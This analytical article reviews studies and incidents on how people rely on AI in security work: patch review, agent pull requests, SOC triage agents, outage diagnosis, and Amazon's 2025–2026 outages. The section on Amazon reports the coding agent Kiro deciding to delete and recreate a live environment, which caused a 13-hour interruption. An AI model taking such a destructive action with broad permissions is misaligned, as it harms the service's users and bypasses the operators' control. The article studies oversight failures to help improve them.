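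There is also evidence of a bias against AI-written code. For *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals, then excluded those who withheld consent or failed attention checks, leaving 93. Each participant saw four real vulnerabilities in Java programs, including a folder-name flaw like the one in the upload example. For each vulnerability, they chose between two patches (small changes that fix the flaw), one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

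After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them choose again. Participants switched patches in 32 of 186 cases (17%) when the one they had chosen was labeled "AI", compared with 12 of 186 (6%) when it was labeled "human".

The whole difference comes from the students, who switched away from "AI" patches 19% of the time and from "human" patches 6% of the time. The professionals switched twice in 28 cases under each label, but 14 professionals are too few to show that experience removes the bias. At the students' rate, they would have switched away from "AI" patches about five times instead of two, and a gap that small could be due to chance.

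The experiment may also exaggerate the bias, because telling people who wrote a patch and immediately asking them to choose again suggests that authorship should matter. Even so, people kept the "AI" patch 83% of the time, and more than 70% of their written explanations didn't mention who had written it.

Switching patches isn't quite underreliance either, because participants lost nothing by it. Both patches in each pair passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that both worked. Participants also had to pick one of the two, whereas a reviewer who dislikes an agent's pull request can reject it and leave the vulnerability open, which would be harmful underreliance.

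Before they saw any labels, participants rated each patch on five-point scales. A one-point advantage in how well they understood the way a patch removed the vulnerability multiplied the odds of their choosing it by about 2.5. Believing that the patch did remove the vulnerability had a slightly smaller effect (2.1 times per point), and believing that it preserved the program's existing behaviour had about the same effect (2.6 times). At the end, 86% said readability had influenced their decisions and 82% said the comments had, but only 43% said the number of lines changed had.

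It makes sense to prefer a patch one can understand, because someone will have to maintain it. Participants also seem to have put security first when they noticed that it conflicted with clarity. One chose the patch that was harder to read because the clearer one skipped a check on file names. But a model can explain a wrong fix as clearly as a right one. Every patch in the experiment worked, so we still need an experiment that measures how often people would choose a clear patch that was wrong over an obscure one that was right.

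When explaining their choices, professionals mentioned security less often than students did (27% of answers, compared with 49%) and good coding practice more often. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken correctness for granted because they knew the patches had passed the tests. If so, the test results convinced them that the code worked, as a good description might convince someone else, and they turned their attention to style. Their trust was justified in this case, but it would not have been in the upload example, where the tests also passed.

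### Agent-written security changes on GitHub

GitHub's public records show how reviewers handle agents' pull requests outside experiments. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of these pull requests, submitted between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, and found 1,293 that concerned security. Maintainers had merged 61.5% of the security-related ones that had closed, compared with 77.3% of agents' other pull requests and 79.2% of security-related pull requests by human authors in the same projects.

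Much of this is due to the size of the changes, although Siddiq and colleagues partly read it as healthy suspicion of AI in sensitive code. Agents' security pull requests touch about twice as many files as their other pull requests and have much longer descriptions, and reviewers reject big changes more often, whatever they concern. The researchers split the pull requests into three groups by description length, the only measure of size they had for all of them.

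| Length of description | Security: merged | Other: merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| All | 61.5% | 77.3% |

Three-quarters of the security pull requests were in the longest group. If the other pull requests had had the same mix of lengths, about 66% of them would have merged, and the gap in merge rates would have been under 5 points instead of 16. Siddiq and colleagues didn't make this adjustment when they compared agents with human authors, so size may explain part of that gap too.

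Merge rates also varied widely between agents. Maintainers merged 87% of the security pull requests from OpenAI's Codex but only 50% of those from GitHub's Copilot. The Codex ones had shorter descriptions, typically 42 words compared with Copilot's 336, and probably dealt with simpler problems. Half of Codex's non-security pull requests closed within about a minute of opening, which leaves little time for review. However, the developer who gave Codex the task may have read the code before opening the pull request, and GitHub's record wouldn't show that.

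Like the approval rate for permission prompts, none of these rates can show overreliance, because we can't tell from them which changes were wrong. Reviewers who merge 61.5% of pull requests might be catching nearly every flaw, or they might be merging flawed and sound changes at the same rate.

Rejection can also have little to do with quality. Agents make it easy to try something and abandon it, and a maintainer may close a pull request because its author has stopped replying. When a reviewer finds a flaw and the agent fixes it, the pull request counts as accepted, so a merge doesn't show whether the reviewer caught anything.

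Comparing the quality of the code reviewers accept with that of the code they reject is more informative. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) used a different filter to select 675 security-related pull requests from the same collection. They checked each one with Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns known to cause security problems. It flagged at least one new problem in 104 of the pull requests, or 15%. With the five agents' results added together, it flagged about 14% of the merged pull requests and 13% of the rejected ones.

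If reviewers had been screening out these problems, we would expect the rejected pull requests to have clearly more of them. They didn't, so reviewers don't seem to have based their decisions on these problems. But Semgrep matches patterns, so some of its alerts will be false alarms that a good reviewer would rightly ignore. It also misses flaws that don't fit a pattern, which reviewers may have been better at catching. The pull request with the most alerts, 109, was among those rejected. The result is a reason to suspect that review lets detectable flaws through, but it doesn't measure how many.

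The same researchers checked whether better explanations help an agent's work get accepted. They used a classifier to decide whether each commit message (the short note attached to a set of changes) gave both what had changed and why. Messages that did belonged to accepted pull requests 46% of the time, compared with 58% for messages that didn't. Most of this difference comes from two agents. Codex tends to write poor messages and have its work accepted anyway, while Devin tends to write good messages and have its work accepted less often. Within each agent's work, good messages made almost no difference for Claude Code and Copilot, but went with somewhat higher acceptance for Codex and much lower acceptance for Devin. In the other study, long descriptions went with rejection. So there is no sign on GitHub that well-written text gets agents' work past reviewers, at least not often enough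 to change acceptance rates. These studies can't show whether good text helps a particular flaw get through.

It is also unclear whether reviewers are becoming more or less careful. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review on GitHub, but that by early 2026 this share had fallen towards the rate for human-written ones, about 14%. They contrast this with a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, much as people come to pay less attention to repeated warnings. Both findings could be true if more pull requests now get a review but each review is less thorough.

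Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written pull requests get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who asked the agent for the change counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. In 40% of agent-written pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the change. The developer didn't write the code and may be reading it for the first time, which supports calling it a review. But they also chose the task, wrote the instructions and want the result, and if they misunderstood the problem when they asked, they are likely to misunderstand it the same way when they approve.

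## Triaging alerts and responding to incidents

When an analyst wrongly closes a security alert, the mistake tends to go unnoticed unless the attacker does something more conspicuous. Mistakes in code review are easier to catch later because the flaw stays in the code, where another reviewer, a test or a customer may still find it.

### One alert, from login to verdict

An "impossible traveller" alert means that one account has logged in from two places too far apart for someone to have travelled between them in the time between logins. Suppose someone logs in to a finance employee's account from São Paulo at 2:05 a.m., 25 minutes after a login from Leeds. An AI tool searches the company's records for context. It finds that the employee often uses a VPN, which can make a login seem to come from another country, and finds no unusual activity after the login. It then writes a three-sentence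 summary concluding that the VPN probably explains the login and that the alert is benign.

The analyst can close the alert, escalate it to a senior colleague, or contain the threat by locking the account and ending its open sessions. To check the summary properly, the analyst would need to find out whether the São Paulo address belongs to the VPN and whether the search for unusual activity covered the employee's mailbox, where an attacker might have set up a rule to forward invoices. Each check takes a few minutes, but nothing in the summary indicates that either is needed.

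Some companies no longer have an analyst make this decision. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), one of the security chiefs interviewed, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already used a language model to automate the triage of impossible-traveller alerts.

### Why a wrong "benign" is hard to notice

If the model wrongly labels the login an attack, somebody will find out, either because the analyst investigates or because the employee can't log in the next morning and complains. If the model wrongly labels an attack benign and the analyst agrees, nobody complains, so the team doesn't learn that the model was wrong.

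Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They used 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity. A staged attack had caused 225 of them. An agent received one alert at a time, searched the surrounding records, and either dismissed the alert or escalated it to an analyst. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the agent's work, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst dismissed 70.2%.

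The full counts for the best one follow from its published scores:

| | Escalated | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack alerts** | 134 | 91 |
| **Harmless alerts** | 1 | 1,021 |

An analyst who handled only the escalated alerts would find that 134 of 135 were real and would reasonably conclude that the agent was excellent, because the 91 alerts it missed would not reach that analyst.

The team could recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts. In this test, 8% of the dismissed alerts were attacks, so rechecking about 35 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But attacks made up 18% of all alerts in the test, and they are far rarer in most SOCs. If one alert in 1,000 came from an attack and the agent still missed 40% of those, the team would have to recheck about 7,400 dismissed alerts for the same chance.

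The 40% figure probably overstates the danger. The model is old, and all 225 attack alerts came from one campaign, most of them from automated scans of a web server. A SOC can discover a campaign from just one of its alerts, so it could miss 40% of the alerts and still detect the campaign.

### Locking the account first

One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that acting late is riskier than acting on a model's mistake. If the SOC locks an account by accident, the analyst said, "it's not a big deal, the admin can unlock it the next day." Another analyst thought automated responses were too risky. A SOC manager pointed out that a wrong response could isolate a critical server or block a legitimate partner's domain.

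They may disagree less than it seems, because they have different actions in mind. Let *q* be the chance that the alert is a real attack, *L* the loss from leaving a real attacker alone while someone investigates, and *K* the cost of containing something harmless. Acting immediately is worthwhile when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*K*, or in other words when

*q* > *K* / (*K* + *L*).

Suppose *L* is $100,000. Wrongly locking an employee's account overnight costs perhaps $100, so the analyst should lock it if the chance of an attack is above 0.1%. Wrongly disconnecting a payment server might cost $50,000, so the analyst should disconnect it only if the chance is above 33%.

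So a "benign" verdict can be very likely correct and still not justify closing an alert. If the model is 98% sure that the São Paulo login is harmless, the 2% chance that it is harmful is twenty times the threshold for locking the account. The analyst needs to know how confident the model is and whether that confidence is reliable, but the summary contains only the word "benign".

Many of the practitioners drew a similar conclusion and wanted models to lean towards false alarms. That makes sense for a single alert, but false alarms add up. At a threshold of 0.1%, a SOC could lock nearly 1,000 harmless accounts for each real attack it stopped, and employees would soon demand an end to the lockouts. False alarms also use up the attention that analysts need to spot real attacks. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a review of 48 articles, lists a low rate of false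 alarms among its requirements for automated tools, but adds that missed attacks "cannot be afforded". No tool can meet that standard literally, because it would have to escalate every alert to be certain of catching every attack.

### What practitioners think goes wrong

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them, and all had used language models. Late in each interview, the researchers asked how likely and how serious five risks were: invented answers, bias, performance that worsens over time, leaks of sensitive data, and overreliance. Overreliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because the practitioners expected it to lead to missed attacks.

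Most of them blamed human factors rather than the technology. The researchers sorted the explanations into seven groups, and the last column of the table compares each group with the experiments and reviews covered earlier.

| Factor | The practitioners' explanation | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Junior analysts trust suggestions more than senior ones do | Mixed; experts show automation bias too |
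| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently | None so far |
| Normalisation | Growing trust drifts into uncritical acceptance | People heeded repeated security warnings less over three weeks |
| Time pressure | Accepting the output is a shortcut when work piles up | Mixed |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted analysts evaluate less critically | None so far |
| Presentation | A wrong explanation can still be coherent | Supporting explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers |
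| Shared decisions | Analysts feel less accountable when an AI takes part | Stressing accountability may reduce automation bias |

A SOC manager described how several of these could combine. People start to trust a language model because it works in their daily lives. They then use it at work, where it also works, until "at one point, they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" They skip it again, and eventually the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. This is a believable account of how a control could remain on paper after people stop following it, but the researchers classed it as something the manager anticipated, not something that had happened.

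The ratings are perceptions too, and the study design may have raised them. The researchers chose the five risks and defined overreliance as something that "may reduce necessary human oversight", which respondents would find hard to rate as harmless. The practitioners were also volunteers, who may have been unusually interested in language models. A few admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output, which is the most direct evidence of actual behaviour, though others may have done the same without reporting it.

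Some practitioners thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes. If they are right, this conflicts with the common view that these tools help junior staff most, because junior staff would be the least able to check the answers.

It is also unclear whether analysts want to check a model's output. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated. Reviewing a model's verdict falls between the two. By contrast, most of the practitioners in the interview study wanted a model to assist with triage, not take it over. The survey asked about automation in general, and analysts may feel differently about a chatbot they can question. If the survey is right, though, many SOCs are relying on human review as a safeguard even though it is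 the kind of arrangement analysts like least.

### What researchers have measured

None of the studies cited here measured how often professional analysts follow a model's wrong advice during live incidents. Thurner and colleagues propose a future experiment that would come close, in which junior and senior analysts triage alerts under time pressure with and without a model. The nearest evidence so far comes from simulations, mostly with people who don't do this work for a living.

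*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian research agency CSIRO, reports two experiments. In one, 34 people each judged whether six emails were phishing, three alone and three with help from Llama 2, a small model from 2023. In the other, 24 people with a computer science background each judged whether four samples of network traffic showed an intrusion, two alone and two with help from GPT-4. No participant in either experiment was a professional security analyst.

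| | People alone | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phishing emails** | | | |
| Share of phishing caught | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| Share of "phishing" verdicts that were right | 73% | 77% | 60% |
| **Network intrusions** | | | |
| Share of intrusions caught | 59% | 75% | 50% |
| Share of "intrusion" verdicts that were right | 73% | 78% | 100% |

People did better with the model in both tasks, and the improvement was larger in the harder one. But everyone in the intrusion experiment worked alone first and with the model second, so some of the improvement could come from practice. The model's own scores are based on only six emails and four traffic samples. GPT-4's 50% means it caught one intrusion and missed the other, even though the researchers had told it to treat every event as potentially malicious. The miss is only one sample, but it is a reason to doubt that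 a SOC can make a model err towards false alarms just by telling it to.

When people and the model disagreed in the same study, people switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one 28 times and from a right answer to the model's wrong one 8 times. They kept a wrong answer despite the model's right one 14 times. Underreliance was more common than overreliance, but the model gave far more right answers than wrong ones, so people had fewer chances to overrely on it. These counts aren't enough to calculate how often people caught the model's mistakes, because they omit the times people kept a right answer when the model was wrong.

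In the phishing task, the odds that people followed the model's advice were nearly five times as high when its wording was definite. Tariq and colleagues conclude that definite wording amplifies errors when the model is wrong. That is probably true, and it fits the earlier finding that people nearly always rely on an answer that begins "I am certain it's". But this experiment is weak evidence for it, because people were misled only three times in the phishing task. The researchers also didn't vary the wording themselves, so the model may have used definite wording for emails that were easy to judge anyway.

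One participant in the intrusion task thought a sample was an intrusion. The model classified it as normal, but its output also flagged values that looked somewhat suspicious. The participant noticed this conflict, which a verdict alone would not have revealed, and kept their original judgment.

Rajhans (2025), who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested ways of presenting a model's reasons in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of these displays:

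| What came with the AI's recommendation | Right decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A bar showing the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| The confidence bar, with the reasoning one click away | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Prose explanations were the fastest to use and among the least accurate. According to Rajhans, people read them quickly and sometimes accepted them uncritically, which led novices to rely on them too much. People spent longer inspecting explanations of what would have changed the recommendation. For example, an analyst might learn that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address hadn't been on a list of known threats, which is a specific fact to check.

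The study had no group without AI, and its results don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones, so it isn't clear which display would best help an analyst reject bad advice. It also isn't clear why the same kind of prose did so much better when analysts had to click to see it than when it was already visible. The "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust the tool, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that they trust it at the right times. Oddly, Rajhans recommends prose as the main form of explanation for junior analysts, the group that it seemed to mislead.

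Some evidence comes from professionals, but it is more about the tools than about people's reliance on them. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Incident summaries written by a model alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts worked on with the model were more readable and consistent and took less effort. The paper also describes a ten-month study by Singh and colleagues of 45 analysts in a single SOC, who mostly used GPT-4 to understand commands, scripts and data rather than to make decisions for them. This is somewhat reassuring, but an analyst who gets a wrong answer about what a command does may then make the wrong decision themselves.

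Hahn and colleagues spent six months working inside a company's SOC and building tools with its analysts. The analysts were quick to reject bad output, at least when they could see the mistakes on screen. An early version of one tool wrote database queries with generic or invented values, and the analysts complained and found it disruptive. They used it more once they could paste in their own logs and the researchers had added examples from the analysts' work.

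### Whether analysts lose their skills

Skill loss would make every other problem in this section worse. The cost-benefit rule for checking includes the chance that a check would find the error. If analysts get worse at investigating alerts themselves, that chance falls, and checking becomes less worthwhile even for a conscientious analyst.

In *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) draw on earlier research on automation bias to argue that there is cause for concern, and they recommend keeping experienced analysts at the centre of the work. An analyst in the interview study raised the same concern, asking how many people can still read a conventional map. The analyst expected the problem to get "exponentially worse over time" and to end with a generation of staff who couldn't work without the tools. These are arguments and predictions,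 since neither study tested analysts' unaided skills before and after they started using a model.

The CSIRO experiment is weak evidence in the other direction. In the phishing task, people who had the model's help first and then worked alone kept improving after the help stopped. Tariq and colleagues suggest that the model taught them something. But scores also rose for people who started alone, so practice may explain the improvement, and a half-hour session with six emails can't show what happens over a year. In the intrusion task, 40% of participants reported learning a significant amount, compared with 15% in the phishing task, which at least suggests that a model can teach people something when the material is new to them.

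Both effects could occur in the same SOC. A senior analyst may learn something useful from a model's explanation of an unfamiliar log format, because they already know what an attack looks like. A new analyst normally learns that by working through hundreds of routine alerts, and routine alerts are the first thing a SOC will hand to a model. In the interview study, an engineer was pleased that juniors now ask a tool their questions and leave senior staff free for more important work. This saves time, but the seniors lose a chance to notice what the juniors have misunderstood.

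### What a plausible wrong diagnosis looks like

On-call engineers face a similar problem when they ask a model why a system has failed. Finding the original fault, called root cause analysis, is difficult because a fault in one component often shows up as an error in another.

Suppose the disk on a shop's database server fills up, and two minutes later the checkout service starts to report timeouts. A model might diagnose a memory leak in the checkout service and recommend restarting it. The diagnosis looks sensible because the service is timing out and memory leaks do cause timeouts. A restart may even clear the backlog for a few minutes, which would seem to confirm the diagnosis. The engineer could rule out a leak by glancing at the memory graph, but might not bother if restarting the service is quicker.

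*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) identifies 16 kinds of reasoning failure, and this invented diagnosis contains at least two of them. It blames the component that reported the symptom, and it cites as evidence a memory leak that isn't in the data. If the model went on to look only at the checkout service, it would show a third kind, anchoring, which is settling on one explanation too early and neglecting the alternatives.

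The researchers tested six models on 300 faults from two cloud applications, with 48,000 runs across different configurations. The models received the alerts from each fault and information about how the application's components were connected. They had to name the faulty component and the type of fault, and trace how the fault had spread. The best model's first choice was completely right 31% of the time on the smaller application, and the best result on the larger one was 3.5%.

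These were open models from 2024 and 2025, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about today's best systems. The gap between possible and correct diagnoses is more useful. In one set-up on the smaller application, 72% of Llama 3.3's first choices traced a valid path, meaning that the trouble could have spread along real connections in the way it described. Only 23% had the right component and fault type. At least 49% therefore fitted the layout of the system but got the component or fault type wrong. An engineer who checked only whether an explanation fitted that layout would have accepted all of these.

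A model can also produce a diagnosis without enough information to support one. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google, GitHub and Atlassian for *CloudIR-Bench*. They removed any sentences that gave away the cause or the fix, and asked eight models to supply both. One report describes worldwide delays in Gmail delivery on a day in April 2022. The cause was a configuration change that affected how Gmail handled traffic, and engineers fixed the problem by reversing the change. The symptoms in the summary would also fit an overloaded server or a failed network link. A careful engineer would say the cause was unclear and ask for the logs, but the models were asked to name a cause.

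The models tended to suggest generic fixes rather than the specific steps the engineers had taken. Generic advice is hard to reject because it is rarely wrong. "Review recent changes and monitor error rates" would suit almost any outage, so it doesn't show whether the model has interpreted the current one correctly.

Tran and colleagues scored each answer by how similar its wording and meaning were to the real one, which created a version of the reviewer's problem. On the main measure of meaning, the models' top-ranked causes averaged between 77 and 82 out of 100 for every model and every company, but they warn that an answer can score well and still name the wrong cause. For example, "a configuration change overloaded the mail servers" and "a hardware fault overloaded the mail servers" are nearly the same sentence, but only the first would lead an engineer to reverse the change.

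In alert triage, agents can mistake a search that finds nothing for evidence that an alert is harmless. When the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested found no records related to an attack alert, four of the five set-ups dismissed it at least 88% of the time. One of those four dismissed 98.6% of such alerts, compared with 30.3% of attack alerts for which at least one search found something. An empty result can be good evidence if the search was good, but in these tests it did not make an attack any less likely. Across the five set-ups, the agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 18.4% of those were attacks, compared with 18.0% of all alerts.

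The agents did not look harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although nobody will check a dismissal. Asking an agent to review its own verdicts made them less accurate. In one set-up the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and in another it corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Review by a separate agent that couldn't see the first one's reasoning worked much better.

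An analyst who reads "no related activity found" could easily make the same mistake as the agents, because the sentence is true and sounds like a finding. The agent may only have searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. The query tool in Hahn and colleagues' study shows another way this could happen. If a model fills in a query with an invented username, the query may run without an error and correctly return nothing. The analyst has to see the query to spot this, but most summaries leave it out because it makes them harder to read.

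## Changing live systems on an AI tool's advice

After settling on a diagnosis, an on-call engineer usually changes the live system by restarting a service, editing a setting or installing new code. If the diagnosis came from a model and is wrong, customers start to notice at this point.

### How a change gets approved

In a typical large company, one engineer proposes a change and writes down what it should do, and at least one other person approves it before it goes live. Emergency fixes and small routine changes often need less documentation and review. A good approver asks whether the change is right, how far the damage would spread if it were wrong (engineers call this the "blast radius"), and how the team would undo it. Restoring the previous version of a program may take minutes, but the team can't restore a deleted database without a backup.

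Trying a change on a few servers first can reduce losses more than adding a reviewer. Suppose a shop loses $20,000 for every minute its website is down, and its engineers need 30 minutes to notice and reverse a bad change. A bad change on every server then costs $600,000. A second reviewer who stops half of the bad changes would cut the average loss per bad change to $300,000. Trying each change on 1% of the servers for half an hour would cut it to about $6,000. But the trial won't catch a fault that appears only under heavy traffic, and it won't limit the damage from a change to something all the servers share.

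An AI tool can advise an engineer who changes a live system, or it can make the change itself. Amazon has had a publicly disputed incident of each kind.

### The March 2026 outages

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week in early March 2026. Details have come out about two outages. On 2 March, shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The broadcaster NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, reports about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and names Amazon's AI assistant, Q, as part of the cause. On 5 March, the website and app failed for about six hours, and customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg,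 2026). According to the internal documents, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, and somebody had made the change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

On 10 March, Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at a weekly meeting that is normally optional. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes the meeting's briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their features. According to the newspaper, the note also required a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the reference to generative AI was removed from the note before the meeting.

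Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company said none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who edits a setting because a tool recommended it has made an AI-assisted change that contains no AI-written code. The accounts also cover different periods. Amazon was counting incidents from one week, while the trend described in the internal documents went back to the third quarter of 2025. The denial about approvals is also compatible with much of the reporting. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, under which engineers needed two people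 to review each change. This new approval requirement applies to all changes, not just those made with AI.

The accounts of the senior sign-off are harder to reconcile. The Financial Times attributes the requirement to a note the paper had seen, but Amazon denied it again in a statement to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. A manager may have announced a rule that the company never adopted, but that is a guess. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the extra senior reviews as fact, which goes beyond the evidence.

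Amazon hasn't said which incident involved the wiki. If Q did contribute to the 2 March outage, and only one incident involved AI, then the wiki incident must be that outage, but no source confirms this. There is less reason to connect the wiki with the six-hour outage, which has its own reported cause. Amazon lost about fifty times as many orders in that outage as in the one on 2 March. If the internal documents are right, the approval step failed because someone bypassed it, not because a reviewer believed a fluent answer.

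### From an old wiki page to a live system

Amazon hasn't published the wiki page, the engineer's question or the change, so the following example is invented. Suppose that, according to a wiki page from 2023, only the Canadian website uses a certain store of saved delivery estimates, and engineers can safely clear it. The company later moves every other country's website to the same store, but nobody updates the page. In 2026, an engineer asks an AI tool how to fix some wrong estimates in Canada. The tool recommends clearing the store and adds that other countries won't be affected. The engineer clears it, and delivery estimates disappear worldwide.

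The tool made nothing up in this example. If it cited the page, an engineer who opened it would find support for the advice. Comparing an answer with its source is a good way to catch invented facts, but it doesn't show whether the source is out of date. To check that, the engineer needs evidence from the live system, such as a list of the services now using the store.

An engineer who had found the page without the tool might have been more suspicious. Old pages often show a date, broken links or the name of someone who left years ago. A model's answer can omit these signs and restate the old fact in the present tense, so it reads like a description of the system today.

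Documentation goes out of date faster than people tend to expect. If each fact on a wiki has a 2% chance of becoming false every month, about 78% of the facts are still true after a year and 48% after three years. If advice depends on three separate facts, each a year old, the chance that all three are still true is also only 48%.

Amazon's word "inferred" could also mean that the page never contained the advice and that the tool drew a conclusion the page didn't support even when it was new. In that case, opening the page could have exposed the error.

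A check could have worked at any of four points, and the earliest is the wiki itself. Each page could have an owner who reviews it regularly. This is worth doing for a few critical procedures, but a large company has far too many pages to keep them all current, and it is hard to predict which one somebody will act on.

Wharton recommends making agents cite up-to-date sources. A tool could also display the age of each page beside its advice, which would restore a warning sign that readers lose when they see only the advice. Page age is unreliable, though, because a recent edit may have only corrected a spelling mistake. It would be better for the tool to look up the current configuration.

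Amazon's statement doesn't settle whether the engineer, who was the human check, relied too much on the tool. If one quick command would have listed everything that used the store in the example, the engineer should have run it. If the wiki was the only description anyone had, the engineer was unlucky, and the company had provided nothing else to check the advice against. A second reviewer would have helped only by bringing different evidence, since a colleague who read the same wiki or asked the same tool would probably have approved the change too.

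The last point for a check is the system that carried out the change. Amazon places the fault here, saying that its systems allowed an engineer's error to have a broader impact than it should have. In the example, the software could refuse to clear saved data for more than one country at a time. This is probably the best place for a check, because it works whether the mistake comes from a model, a wiki or an engineer, and nobody has to suspect the advice. But it only works if someone thought of the limit beforehand.

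Amazon also said that the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is harder to accept. By Amazon's own account, the engineer was following wrong advice from an AI tool, so the tool was part of the cause. It may not be the part most worth fixing, since an engineer could have made the same mistake after reading the wiki, and a better safeguard would have contained it either way.

### An agent with an engineer's permissions

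In the earlier incident, in December 2025, the AI tool made the change itself. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had let its coding agent Kiro make some changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service was running, and a 13-hour interruption followed.

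Amazon called this "an extremely limited event". It affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role. A role is a set of permissions, and a program run under a role can do whatever the role allows. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

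Kiro may have asked before deleting the environment and received approval, or the engineer may have configured it not to ask. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. Both details suggest that no second person had to approve the deletion, although Amazon hasn't said so directly.

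Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. It is right that the permissions were a problem, since a role that lets one person delete a running service is dangerous whoever uses it. Its argument is less convincing about how likely the mistake was. An engineer trying to repair a cost calculator would normally know that deleting its environment takes it offline, and would try something smaller first. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, made a similar point to Tech Brew. He said that people act with some understanding of their surroundings and of what they shouldn't do, while an AI will use whatever it has access to to reach its goal. A role that was tolerable for a careful engineer may therefore be too broad for an agent working on that engineer's behalf. Access control and autonomy are hard to separate because an agent's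 permissions largely determine what it can do on its own.

Peer review would probably have been more useful here than in the wiki case. A colleague can object to deleting a live service without knowing that a page is out of date, because the danger is visible in the request. But the usefulness of review depends on who counts as a peer and whether the rule covers access by agents, and The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify either. Reviewers who see such requests all day may also stop reading them, as developers seem to do with permission prompts.

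The two sides also disagree about how many incidents there were. The Financial Times reported a second AWS incident involving an AI tool, and Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". In the newspaper's later article, Amazon's position was that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", a narrower denial that does not rule out an internal failure.

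### Outages without AI

None of this shows that AI tools make changes more likely to fail. If engineers use AI for half of their changes, about half of the failed changes will involve AI even if it makes no difference to the risk. Amazon had set a goal for 80% of its engineers to use Kiro every week, according to Engadget, so AI tools should be involved in many of its incidents by coincidence. A fair test would compare the failure rates of similar changes made with and without AI, but none of the reports on Amazon includes those figures.

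Ordinary changes often go wrong, as in two large outages in November 2026. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked either outage to AI.

On 12 November, Microsoft 365, which includes email and office services, failed worldwide for about a day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a hidden defect in the servers that handled connections to its email service. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity that day, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Under the extra load, the defect made servers stop responding. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, cites a Microsoft executive who attributed this to "lock contention", in which parts of a program block each other while waiting for the same resource.

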